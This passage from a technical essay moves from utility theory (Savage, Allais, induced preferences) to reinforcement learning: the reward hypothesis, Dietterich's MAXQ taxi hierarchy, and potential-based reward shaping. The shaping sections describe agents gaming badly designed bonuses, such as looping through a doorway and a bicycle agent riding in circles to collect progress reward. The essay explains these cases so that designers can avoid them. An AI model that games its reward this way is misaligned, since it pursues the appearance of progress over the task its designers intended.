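Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to him and he had a 0.9 chance of finding some at the supermarket. Being there was worth 9 before the news and is worth 0 after it, while chocolate is still worth 10. As with Miriam's vaccination, a list of the two values wouldn't show which one depends on the other.

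Yudkowsky also uses the distinction against the claim that everyone is ultimately selfish. In his example, a philosopher says that a mother helps her son only because it makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. Yudkowsky calls this reply a type error, because the philosopher has switched from the utilities of outcomes to the expected utility of an action. Whatever the mother chooses will have the highest expected utility for her, but that doesn't tell us whether she was trying to bring about her own happiness or her son's survival.

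Still, Savage's arithmetic does turn expected utilities into utilities, and it is valid when his condition holds. An average of averages is the overall average if the weights are right, which is also why Jeffrey's axiom gave the same value for Miriam's vaccination however she divided up the possibilities. Savage's doubts about final consequences also apply to Yudkowsky's example, which gives the outcome "sister lives" a utility of 1. Her life after pneumonia could go well or badly, so the 1 is already an average over the ways it might go. If nobody can describe a truly final outcome, then all the utilities people write down are expected utilities, and a program that did not convert them would have no utilities to use.

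I think Yudkowsky is right about what the number means and Savage is right about what one can do with it. A sensible programmer would allow the conversion but store the 9 together with the 10 and the 0.9 it came from, so that it would be clear which number to recompute after the news about the earthquake. Allowing the conversion doesn't support the selfish philosopher's argument, because the number attached to pushing the boy clear still comes from what happens to the boy.

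### A job in Leeds or York

Even an explicit conversion can fail if the agent must make a decision before the gamble is over. Savage noticed this difficulty and remarked that a prize is often an opportunity to choose among several acts, as when a cash prize lets the winner buy things they couldn't otherwise afford. He suggested letting the best of these acts represent the whole set, "at least in a first attack", which works if the winner chooses after winning.

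Suppose Ruth's employer is about to send her to a job in either Leeds or York, and she has to rent a flat. Either job is worth 10 to her if the flat is in the same city and 2 if it isn't. If she can sign the lease after she hears where the job is, a 50–50 gamble between the two jobs is worth 10. If she has to sign first, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, although either job would be worth 10 if she knew in advance that she was getting it.

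| Chance of Leeds | Lease signed after the news | Lease signed before the news | Best lease to sign before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | York |
| 0.25 | 10 | 8 | York |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | Either |
| 0.75 | 10 | 8 | Leeds |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Leeds |

The difference between the two columns of values is what early news is worth to Ruth. At even odds, it is worth 4.

If Ruth signs first, no pair of utilities for "job in Leeds" and "job in York" can reproduce her values. Each job is worth 10 when it is certain, so both utilities would have to be 10, and every gamble between the jobs would then be worth 10 too. Her preferences among jobs break the **independence axiom** of expected-utility theory, which requires that someone who is indifferent between two prospects stays indifferent when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Ruth is indifferent between the two jobs. But mixing each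 of them half and half with York gives York for certain in one case and the 50–50 gamble in the other, and she values the first at 10 and the second at 6. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* describes independence as the axiom that makes preferences linear in probabilities, but Ruth's values fall and then rise again as the chance of Leeds increases.

Now suppose another firm offers Ruth a job in Hull that is worth 8, flat included. She prefers Leeds to Hull and York to Hull, but she takes Hull over the gamble between them. This seems to violate Savage's **sure-thing principle**, under which someone who would prefer one act to another whichever event occurs should also prefer it before she knows which will occur. An observer who saw only her choices of job might think she was confused or couldn't stand uncertainty.

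Her preferences among combinations of a job and a flat fit expected-utility theory. The strange pattern appears only when we leave out the flat. Economists call preferences like hers among jobs alone **induced preferences**, because they result from the best choice of something else, in this case the flat. Jan Mossin made the point in 1969 about people who have to decide how much to spend before they know their future income. Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1972 that the timing of such decisions affects which lotteries people choose. In 1979, David Kreps and Evan Porteus related induced preferences to a version of the theory in which it matters when people learn the result of a gamble.

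Suppose Ruth can also rent a third flat, in a village on the railway between the two cities, that is worth 7 with either job. She will rent it if the chance of the Leeds job is between 3/8 and 5/8, and each job then has a utility of 7. If the chance is higher, she will rent in Leeds, and the Leeds job has a utility of 10 and the York job a utility of 2. So each job has a definite utility as long as the best lease stays the same, but the number depends on the lease. Mark Machina's 1984 treatment of induced preferences used a similar idea, a utility function that applies locally, to gambles close to a given one.

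An intermediate outcome can therefore have the same utility in every gamble if the agent decides nothing until she knows the outcome, or if the same decision is best whatever the outcome is. Savage's condition must also hold, so that the event that determines the outcome doesn't change what the outcome is worth.

When these conditions fail, the remedy is to describe the options more fully. Drechsler explains that Savage would replace the cook's option "break the egg into the bowl" with "break it into the bowl and, if that's a disaster, have toast" and "break it into the bowl and, if that's a disaster, take the family to a restaurant". Ruth can likewise choose between "accept the gamble and rent in Leeds" and "accept the gamble and rent in York", with pairs of jobs and flats as the outcomes. Her preferences then satisfy the axioms again, but she has four outcomes to value instead of two.

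### Disliking a gamble for its own sake

Ruth dislikes the gamble only because it may leave her with the wrong flat. Other people seem to dislike a gamble even when they have no lease to sign. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices, each decided by drawing one of a hundred tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
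| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe million in the first choice and the risky option in the second. Within each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, and the two choices are identical on the other eleven tickets, so the sure-thing principle requires choosing the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. Binmore recounts that Savage himself answered inconsistently when he met Allais in Paris, and that Savage revised his answers.

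Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, asks whether people who don't revise their answers are failing to take the best means to their ends. She imagines Frieda, who has the usual Allais preferences. In the second choice, Frieda decides only after hearing whether the ticket is among the last eleven. If it is, she will want the certain million. But beforehand she prefers the risky option and knows she will change her mind, so she accepts an offer to commit her to the risky option for a small fee. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up with less than if she had taken the risky option without paying the fee.

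Thoma says that whether Frieda is defeating her own ends, as she clearly appears to be, depends on whether those ends include her attitudes to gambles.

If attitudes to gambles can be ends, then Frieda's end is the risky option before the news and the certain million after it, and each time she does what best serves that end. But this defence permits far too much. Thoma argues that it could also be instrumentally rational for a person who loved certainty enough to choose a guaranteed result that was worse than every possible result of an uncertain alternative.

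Now suppose only outcomes are ends, and gambles are means to them. Paying the fee is then a mistake, but Frieda can avoid it without adopting the preferences that expected-utility theory requires. Thoma compares her to the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. He could trade 40 cookies for a 50% chance of 100 or refuse, and neither choice obviously serves his desire for cookies better. If either attitude to risk is permissible, Frieda can refuse to pay the fee and take the risky option after the news, even though she then prefers not to. Her preference about the gamble isn't an end, so ignoring it doesn't frustrate any of her ends.

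Thoma concludes that the argument against Frieda fails on either view, because nobody can show both that Frieda is irrational and that she must change her Allais preferences to become rational. Thoma doesn't say which view is right.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends a principle that would block Frieda's way out. In an online discussion of a different axiom, he says that an option someone could have chosen earlier "should not concern you" later. If he is right, then once Frieda hears about the ticket, she should consider only what she can still get, and her earlier plan gives her no reason to go against her present preference. This is persuasive if the preference expresses what she ultimately wants. But if only outcomes are ends, the certain million and the risky option are both still permissible, so looking forward doesn't settle which she should choose.

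If Frieda can set aside a preference whenever acting on it would leave her worse off, one might also ask in what sense she still has it. Thoma's doctoral thesis, *Advice for the Steady* (2017), offers a partial answer by suggesting that we understand preferences as dispositions to choose. The standard requirements of decision theory can then be justified to people who want their dispositions to stay stable over time and across situations. Instrumental rationality is more permissive for everyone else.

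If only outcomes are ends, we still need to define an outcome, which brings back Savage's doubts about Jones's car. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that even the "safe" million is a gamble, since its owner may fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Replacing a group of possibilities with their average utility doesn't change the result in expected-utility theory, but it can in Lara Buchak's rival theory, risk-weighted expected utility. Her theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of that chance as the weight.

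A gamble that is equally likely to yield utilities of 0, 1 and 2 has an expected utility of 1. Its risk-weighted value is 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. Now suppose we treat the two lower outcomes as a single prospect, a 50–50 gamble between 0 and 1. This prospect has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The value of the whole gamble then falls to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9, even though the final outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

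Buchak's theory is meant to permit Allais preferences, and it does when chances are squared and the sums of money are given suitable utilities. Thoma and Weisberg replaced each sum with a bell-shaped spread of ways that a life could go with that money. Under the same version of the theory, the risky option in the first choice then scored higher, by 0.900 to 0.887. They could recover the usual preferences only by assuming implausibly predictable lives and an implausibly extreme or specific attitude to risk, though they allow that other models might do better. Buchak defended the theory in *Replies to Commentators*. In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) raised technical and philosophical problems with both of her replies.

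The philosopher Edward McClennen held that agents decide for themselves where an outcome ends and treat whatever follows as a black box. Thoma and Weisberg object that risk-weighted recommendations would then depend on how someone describes the problem. The million might count as a sure thing today and as a gamble tomorrow, when its owner starts thinking about interest rates.

### From whole histories to rewards

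In reinforcement learning, the corresponding question is whether the worth of a whole history can be divided among its steps. The first section assumed that it can, by treating the utility of a history as the discounted sum of its rewards. According to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's **reward hypothesis**, it always can, in the sense that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward.

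Michael Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), worked out which preferences make the hypothesis true. They start with preferences over gambles on whole histories and require them to satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of expected-utility theory:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
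- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** the axiom that Ruth's preferences among jobs break.

These axioms give every history a utility, but the utility need not be a sum of rewards. For that, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time. In words, putting the same step in front of two different futures multiplies the difference between them by the discount factor for that step, whatever the two futures are. If t is the step and A and B are the futures, then

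U(t then A) − U(t then B) = γ × [U(A) − U(B)]

They state the axiom in terms of gambles. Without discounting, it requires the agent to be indifferent between two fair coin tosses. In the first, heads gives the step followed by A, and tails gives B alone. In the second, heads gives the step followed by B, and tails gives A alone.

Rewards follow in one line. Rearranging the equation shows that U(t then A) − γU(A) is the same for every future A. It depends only on the step, so we can call it the reward r(t), and

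U(t then A) = r(t) + γU(A)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation. Applying it again at each later step gives a discounted sum. The discount factor may differ from step to step, so the familiar version with a single γ requires a further assumption. Silviu Pitis had argued in 2019, also from axioms about preferences, for letting the discount factor vary with the state and action.

Ruth's preferences about jobs and flats satisfy the first four axioms but break the fifth. Her histories have two steps, signing a lease and starting a job. The job in Leeds has a utility 8 higher than the job in York if she has signed in Leeds, and 8 lower if she has signed in York. A discount factor can't be negative, so a first step can shrink or stretch the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. So no rewards for signing in Leeds, signing in York, starting in Leeds and starting in York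 can add up to her utilities.

A designer could get round this by including the lease in the state. Starting a job in Leeds with a lease in Leeds would bring a reward of 10, starting it with a lease in York would bring 2, and signing a lease would bring 0. This method works for any utilities on histories of limited length if the state records everything that has happened so far and the reward at each step is the resulting change in utility. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, measured from its starting point. But an agent with such a state never returns to the same state within a history, and if it stores a separate value for each state, it can't apply what it learned on one route to another that leads to the same place.

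## A simulated taxi: a task divided into subtasks with their own values

Writing the whole past into the state, as in Ruth's case, makes the rewards add up but leaves an agent with little it can reuse. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) takes the opposite approach. It divides a task into subtasks and lets the agent ignore most of the state while working on each one, so the agent can learn a subtask once and use the result wherever that subtask comes up. Earlier hierarchical learners included Dayan and Hinton's "feudal" system of 1993, in which managers set goals for workers. Dietterich's method, MAXQ, brought several of these systems together and introduced the scheme described here, which splits the value of a whole task exactly into parts that belong to different subtasks.

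His main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid with a few walls. Four squares are marked Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. In each episode the taxi starts on a random square, and a passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to a marked square, possibly the same one (the taxi must still pick the passenger up and put them down). The agent has six actions: a move in each of the four directions, Pickup and Putdown. Each action gives a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds 20. Trying to pick up or put down in the wrong place gives a reward of −10. Rewards are not discounted. The taxi can be on 25 squares, the passenger can be at four places or in the taxi, and there are four destinations, so the problem has 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

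The programmer divides the job like this:

- **Root** is the whole job. It consists of Get and Put.
- **Get** means fetching the passenger. It uses Navigate and the action Pickup.
- **Put** means delivering the passenger. It uses Navigate and the action Putdown.
- **Navigate** means driving to a given marked square. It uses the four moves.

Once the agent starts a subtask, it continues until that subtask's end condition holds, then returns to the task above it, as a program returns from a subroutine. Get and Put both use Navigate, so the agent has to learn the way to Red only once.

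### How the value splits

Let V(a, s) be the total reward the agent expects while it carries out a, starting in state s. If a is a single action, this is just its immediate reward. Let Q(i, s, a) be the total reward the agent expects during subtask i if it begins with a and then follows its policy until i is over. Some of this reward comes while a is running and the rest comes afterwards, so

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

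Dietterich calls C the **completion function**. It is the expected reward for completing i once a is over. (With discounting, C would also shrink by a factor of γ for every step that a takes.)

The value of a subtask is the Q of whatever the policy chooses there:

V(i, s) = Q(i, s, a), where a is the policy's choice

Together, the two equations let the agent calculate the value of any task from the values one level down. It only needs to store C for each subtask and V for each single action.

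In Dietterich's example, the passenger is at Red and wants to go to Blue, and the taxi is one square south of Red. The best policy makes one move, picks up the passenger, makes seven more moves and puts the passenger down. These ten actions cost 10 and the delivery brings 20, so the state is worth 10. The total splits as follows:

| Level | Choice | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
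| Root | Get | 12 | The delivery: 20 minus eight actions |
| Get | Navigate to Red | −1 | The pickup |
| Navigate | North | 0 | Nothing, since the taxi has arrived |
| North | | −1 | The move itself |

The value of Get is −1 + 0 − 1 = −2, so the only reason to fetch the passenger is the 12 at the level above. The Bellman equation would give the starting state a single value of 10, which combines the −2 for fetching the passenger with the 12 for having fetched them, whereas MAXQ stores the two separately. Unlike the numbers in the chain from health to pleasure, MAXQ's can be added without double counting, because each reward appears in only one of them.

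The 12 splits in the same way once the passenger is in the taxi. The next move gives a reward of −1, the remaining six moves give −6, Putdown gives 20 − 1 = 19, and nothing is left to do after Put, so the total is −1 − 6 + 19 + 0 = 12.

If the reward for a delivery rose to 30, the stored numbers for Navigate and Get would stay correct, and only those for Root, Put and Putdown would have to change. But the 12 is a cached value, so the agent would have to learn the new number from further trips.

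### A room with two exits

MAXQ also defines what counts as doing a subtask well with a **pseudo-reward**, a number for each state in which the subtask can end. Dietterich usually gave 0 to the states he wanted and a large negative number, such as −100, to the others.

He uses a robot in a two-room maze to show what can go wrong. The robot starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right room through one of two doors, and each move has a reward of -1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The programmer defines one subtask for leaving the left room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, and another for getting from the door to the goal.

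Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper one:

| Door | Moves to the door | Moves from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The best way to leave the room is by the lower door. From there the robot takes the shortest path to the goal. It does both subtasks perfectly but makes eight moves when six would have been enough.

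Dietterich uses this case to distinguish two standards. A policy is **recursively optimal** if the agent does each subtask as well as possible, counting the pseudo-reward, given how it does the subtasks below. A policy is **hierarchically optimal** if it earns the most real reward of all the policies that the division into subtasks allows. Going through the lower door is recursively optimal, and going through the upper door is hierarchically optimal. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may earn less than the best policy overall, because the division into subtasks may rule out the best policy.

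The programmer could correct the robot's choice in the maze by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one, the true values of being at each door. Leaving by the upper door would then score −4 − 2 = −6 and leaving by the lower door −2 − 6 = −8, so the robot would choose the upper door.

These pseudo-rewards must not get into the values for the whole task. If they did, the upper route would be worth −4 − 2 − 2 = −8, because the last two moves would be counted twice. This is the same double counting as in Keeney's pipeline. MAXQ avoids it by learning two completion functions for each subtask. The agent uses one that includes the pseudo-reward to choose actions within the subtask, and one that leaves it out to calculate values for the levels above. When a bonus is added to the overall reward, as in the next case, nothing keeps it out of the values for the whole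 task.

The repair requires the programmer to know how good each door is, which is a large part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dean and Lin showed in 1995 that a program can instead start with guesses, solve the problem, correct the guesses and repeat until the policy is hierarchically optimal. But this repetition may take as long as solving the original problem without subtasks.

The other drawback is that the pseudo-rewards suit only one goal. Suppose the goal is now two moves from the lower door and six from the upper one. The old pseudo-rewards would still send the robot to the upper door, for a total of ten moves instead of four. With a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, the robot would use the lower door and take four moves. Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because a subtask that takes no account of what comes next can be reused before any other subtask, though it may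 not be the best preparation for a particular one.

A programmer can also define several versions of a subtask and let the agent learn which to choose. With one subtask for each door, the robot would compare −4 − 2 with −2 − 6 at the top level and go up. It would also make the right choice for the other goal, but it would have more subtasks to learn.

The taxi doesn't have this problem, because each of its subtasks can end successfully in only one way. For example, driving to Red ends successfully only at Red. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers overlooked the problem because they worked with subtasks of this kind.

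A small mistake in defining success can do much more damage than two wasted moves. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer ends the subtask in the right room when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, because the subtask in the left room also ends at a door. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the left room, where its subtask is to leave again. It keeps completing subtasks and never reaches the goal.

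### What each learner stores

A flat learner, meaning one without subtasks, needs a value for each of the six actions in each of the 500 states, or 3,000 values. Dividing the taxi problem into subtasks at first raises the total to 14,000, because each level has its own table and Navigate needs separate values for each of the four places the taxi might be driving to.

MAXQ stores fewer values by leaving out details that don't affect them. The way to Red is the same whether or not there is a passenger in the taxi, so Navigate needs 400 values instead of 8,000. Every move has a reward of −1, so the agent can store one number for each of the four moves instead of 2,000 in total. Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's starting square, so the value of completing the job after Get depends only on where the passenger started and wants to go. This takes 16 values instead of 500. With all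 such reductions, MAXQ needs 632 values.

A flat learner can't save storage in this way. Its value for going north covers the whole rest of the trip, so it depends on the passenger's location and destination. With discounting, MAXQ would lose part of this saving too, because a delivery after a long drive to the passenger would be worth less than the same delivery after a short one.

Dietterich gives an example in which leaving a variable out of a subtask's state causes a problem. Suppose the taxi has a fuel tank, and running out of fuel ends the trip with a reward of −20. Fuel shouldn't matter to Navigate, since the agent ought to decide whether to refuel before it sets off. But if Navigate's state omits the fuel level, a penalty of −20 sometimes arrives in the middle of a drive, and nothing in that state predicts when. In Dietterich's solution, the programmer assigns each reward to a level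 of the hierarchy. The penalty for each move is assigned to the move itself, and the penalty for running out of fuel is assigned to Root.

### The fickle passenger

For his main experiment, Dietterich made the taxi harder to control. Each move had a 0.8 chance of going in the intended direction, a 0.1 chance of going to the left of it, and a 0.1 chance of going to the right. After the taxi had picked up the passenger and driven one square, the passenger had a 0.3 chance of choosing a new destination. Dietterich compared a flat learner with three versions of MAXQ, tuning the settings of each learner separately and averaging the results over 100 runs.

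All three versions of MAXQ did better than the flat learner at the start, because the subtasks kept them from trying to put down a passenger they hadn't picked up. Without the savings in storage, though, MAXQ took longer than the flat learner to reach a good policy. With them, it reached the hierarchically optimal level after about 40,000 steps, roughly half as many as the flat learner needed. The advantage therefore came more from the storage savings that the subtasks allowed than from the subtasks themselves.

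The flat learner then kept improving until it reached the best possible performance. Strict MAXQ could not, because an agent that had begun driving to Blue had to finish driving there even when the passenger changed their mind.

The last version of MAXQ overcame this by gradually ceasing to commit to subtasks. By the end of learning, it compared all the possible choices from Root downwards before every action and took the first step of the best one. Its performance dipped for a while because it was entering states for which it had not yet learned good values, but it recovered quickly and also reached the optimum. So the division into subtasks was most useful when the agent followed it while learning and was then free to depart from it.

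MAXQ also learned faster than a flat learner in two mazes, about three times as fast in the first and about ten times as fast in the second. In the second maze, however, it stored 52,043 values, while the flat learner needed fewer than 16,704. MAXQ could leave little out there because nearly everything in the state mattered to every subtask.

### Hierarchies after MAXQ

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats MAXQ as an early method but names three ideas from it and its contemporaries that are still central: agents can reason on several time scales, subproblems can have their own value functions, and dividing a long task in a meaningful way can make it easier.

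Researchers now mostly describe subtasks as **options**. An option has a policy and rules for where it can start and when it stops. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*, note that an option often has its own reward, also called a pseudo-reward, separate from the environment's. But they define an option's value to include the reward the agent expects after the option ends. In the taxi example, this would make Get worth 10 instead of −2. The pseudo-reward has therefore remained in use more than MAXQ's practice of separating the reward earned during a subtask from the reward that follows it.

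The source of subtasks has changed most. Dietterich required a programmer to write the whole tree and hoped later research would automate this. Klissarov and colleagues review methods that let agents find subtasks in their own experience, in recordings of earlier behaviour, or with the help of large pretrained models. For instance, a language model can write the reward for a subtask as program code.

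The problem of the two exits arises in one method that learns from experience. In *Hierarchical Representation Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, Steccanella, Totaro and Jonsson (2021) train a program to divide the states into regions so that the agent usually stays in the same region from one step to the next. Each subtask is to cross from one region into a neighbouring one, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 for ending up in the right region. A border can have many crossing points, and the bonus is the same at each, even though some are better places to continue from than others.

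Steccanella and colleagues considered making the bonus depend on the value of what follows, but decided against it. The values in each region would then depend on those in the next region, and so on, so learning the subtasks might be as hard as learning the whole task. Instead, they add the fraction of the next four subtasks that the agent completes successfully. This favours crossing points from which the agent can carry on, and the agent doesn't need to know where it will eventually want to go.

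Learning all the levels at once is also difficult because the value of choosing Get changes as the taxi learns to drive, even though the world stays the same. Get may take 50 steps while the taxi is still bad at driving, and five a few hundred trips later. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of the Bellman equations, since the equation for each level depends on the policy of the other.

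In *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) identify two conditions under which an agent can reliably learn both levels together. Their example is a maze of four rooms with treasures, in which each exit from a room has its own subtask. They measure success against the best plan that uses optimal solutions to the subtasks, which is in effect recursive optimality. This plan is usually worse than the best plan for the undivided problem, and they call the difference a "commonly accepted tradeoff".

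They also support hierarchy with a proof, whereas earlier work had mostly relied on experiments. When the agent has to reach a goal and gets no reward on the way, their limit on the number of episodes it needs is lower than the limit for a similar flat learner by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. With a hundred rooms, the limit is a hundred times lower. These are upper limits for two particular algorithms, and the proof assumes that somebody has already divided the problem into rooms that work in the same way. It therefore supports hierarchy where a good division is available, but doesn't account for the effort of finding one.

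The fickle passenger's problem is also still a subject of research. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can lose reward in two ways by committing itself to subtasks. It may carry on with a subtask after something better has come up. It may also have learned which subtasks to choose on the assumption that it would have to finish them. They built a small grid world in which each step costs 1 and calculated the expected total for every combination:

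| | Must finish each subtask | Can reconsider at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Choices learned for finishing | −12 | −11 |
| Choices learned for reconsidering | −14 | −8 |

Letting the agent reconsider its choice of subtask before finishing it saves one step on average, and letting it learn its choices with reconsideration in mind saves three more. An agent that has learned this way does worst of all if it then has to finish each subtask it starts. In hierarchies with more than two levels, reconsidering can reduce the reward, because the lower subtasks may have different rewards from the ones above.

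*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) revisits MAXQ's trade-off between reuse and performance. Subtasks that don't depend on their context are compact and easy to reuse, but performing each one optimally may not produce the best performance on the whole task. The trade-off is harder for an agent that keeps learning throughout its life, because its subtasks have to keep working in new combinations while it is still changing them.

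An agent may need more experience and computation to discover useful subtasks than to solve the problem without them, which Klissarov and colleagues call a common pitfall. The extra effort is easier to justify if the agent will use the subtasks again. Over thousands of trips, a taxi can save more effort than it took to learn the way to Red, but it probably can't over a single trip.

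## Doorways between rooms: rewarding a subgoal

MAXQ kept its pseudo-rewards out of the values for the whole task. Many programmers instead add the bonus for a subgoal to the agent's actual reward. The agent may then get more reward by collecting the bonus than by reaching the goal.

### Eight routes to a doorway

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the options mentioned in the taxi case. Each option has its own policy and rules for where it can start and when it stops. For example, a robot's option for docking with its battery charger could start wherever the charger is in sight and stop when the robot has docked or can no longer see the charger. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can choose between actions and longer options in the same way.

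Their main example is a grid of four rooms with a doorway between each pair of neighbouring rooms. The agent can move up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it goes in one of the other three directions instead. There are eight options, two for each room, and each option takes the agent to one of that room's two doorways. They stop as soon as the agent is outside the room.

Options help with planning. Suppose the goal is in one of the doorways, and the agent starts with a value of 1 for the goal and 0 for every other cell. In each sweep, it recalculates the value of every cell from the values of the places it can reach next. With single moves, the values spread by one cell per sweep, so most cells still have a value of 0 after two sweeps. The values spread by a whole room per sweep when the agent uses the doorway options, so two sweeps are enough to cover the grid.

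If the goal is in the middle of a room, the doorway options take the agent there only by accident. Sutton, Precup and Singh therefore let the agent use single moves as well. The values spread cell by cell until they reached a doorway, then room by room. By the fourth sweep they were close to correct everywhere.

In these experiments, the programmers wrote the options themselves. An agent can instead learn an option if **subgoal values** make the right doorway worth reaching. The programmer assigns a subgoal value of 1 to the target doorway and 0 to every other place where the option can stop, including the room's other doorway. The value of a cell for this option is the expected discounted reward on the way plus the expected discounted subgoal value of the place where the agent stops. If moves were reliable and there were no other rewards, the values would shrink with each move away from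 the target, as they did along the chain from pleasure back to health. The agent could then find the doorway by always moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

Sutton, Precup and Singh tested this with an agent that moved at random and had no goal. It learned the values for all eight options from the same random moves, because each move through a room gives information about both of that room's doorways.

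### Paying for the doorway

A subgoal value affects only how the agent carries out one option. To save time, a programmer might skip the options and add 1 to the agent's reward whenever it enters the doorway.

Suppose moves are reliable, γ is 0.9, and the agent has to pass through the doorway to reach a goal worth 5. If it steps in and out of the doorway forever, it collects a bonus on every second step. Counted from the first entry, these bonuses are worth

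1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

This is more than the goal is worth, but an agent heading for the goal also collects the first bonus, so the two options should be compared after the first entry. From then on, stepping out and in again forever is worth 5.26 − 1 = 4.26, while the goal is worth 4.5 if it is one step beyond the doorway and 4.05 if it is two steps beyond. The agent will therefore go to the goal if the goal is one step beyond the doorway, and otherwise step in and out of the doorway forever.

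Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They gave it extra reward for making progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in a loop. Part of every loop leads towards the goal, so the agent collects extra reward on each lap and comes out ahead unless it loses as much when it rides away.

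An obvious fix is to give the bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which route is best. Suppose the agent can reach the goal directly in three steps, or in five steps by a detour through the doorway on the second step. The direct route is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05. The detour is worth 0.9 for the bonus plus 0.9⁴ × 5 = 3.28 for the goal, or 4.18 in total, so the agent takes the detour. The state also has to record whether the agent has already received the bonus, which is like putting Ruth's lease into the state.

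### A bonus that cancels

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. The programmer chooses a **potential function**, written Φ (phi), which gives each state a number, such as a guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

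This method is called **potential-based shaping**. In the doorway example, let Φ be 1 in the doorway and 0 everywhere else. Stepping in gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping out gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes one step later. Stepping in and back out therefore gives a total of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

| | Bonus of 1 on entry | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
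| Stepping in | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stepping out | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| One loop, discounted | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Looping forever | 5.26 | 0.53 | 0 |

The middle column leaves out the γ. The agent then loses the whole bonus each time it leaves, but the loss comes one step later, so each loop still yields a small net gain. This gain is enough to keep the agent from a goal worth 5 if the goal is 24 or more steps beyond the doorway.

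The proof that the best policy stays the same takes one line. Add up the discounted bonuses along a path of three steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the path goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the path ends, the programmer has to set the potential of the final state to zero, because otherwise the agent would have a reason to prefer one ending to another. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

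Potential-based shaping shifts the returns of all histories that begin in the same state by the same amount, just as moving the zero shifted all of Miriam's utilities. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is different, because it changes the returns of longer histories more. If γ is 0.9 and an agent gets an extra 1 per step, its return is 10 if it never reaches the goal, but only 6 if it steps straight onto a goal with a reward of 5.

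Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of bonus could make a worse policy look best in some world, so no other form is safe unless the programmer knows something about how the world works. In a particular world, other changes to the rewards may be harmless, such as making a bad route slightly worse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies.

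A potential can also guide an agent through several subgoals in order. *PlatoLTL* (2026) does this for instructions in a temporal logic, a formal language that can express requirements such as visiting one place and then another. Its potential depends on the state and on how much of the instruction the agent has completed. In a simple version, Φ could be the number of doorways the agent has passed in the right order. With γ at 0.9, passing the second doorway adds 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 to the reward, and each step between the first and the second adds 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. Going back through the first doorway doesn't raise the count, so it earns no new bonus.

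### Learning speed and early mistakes

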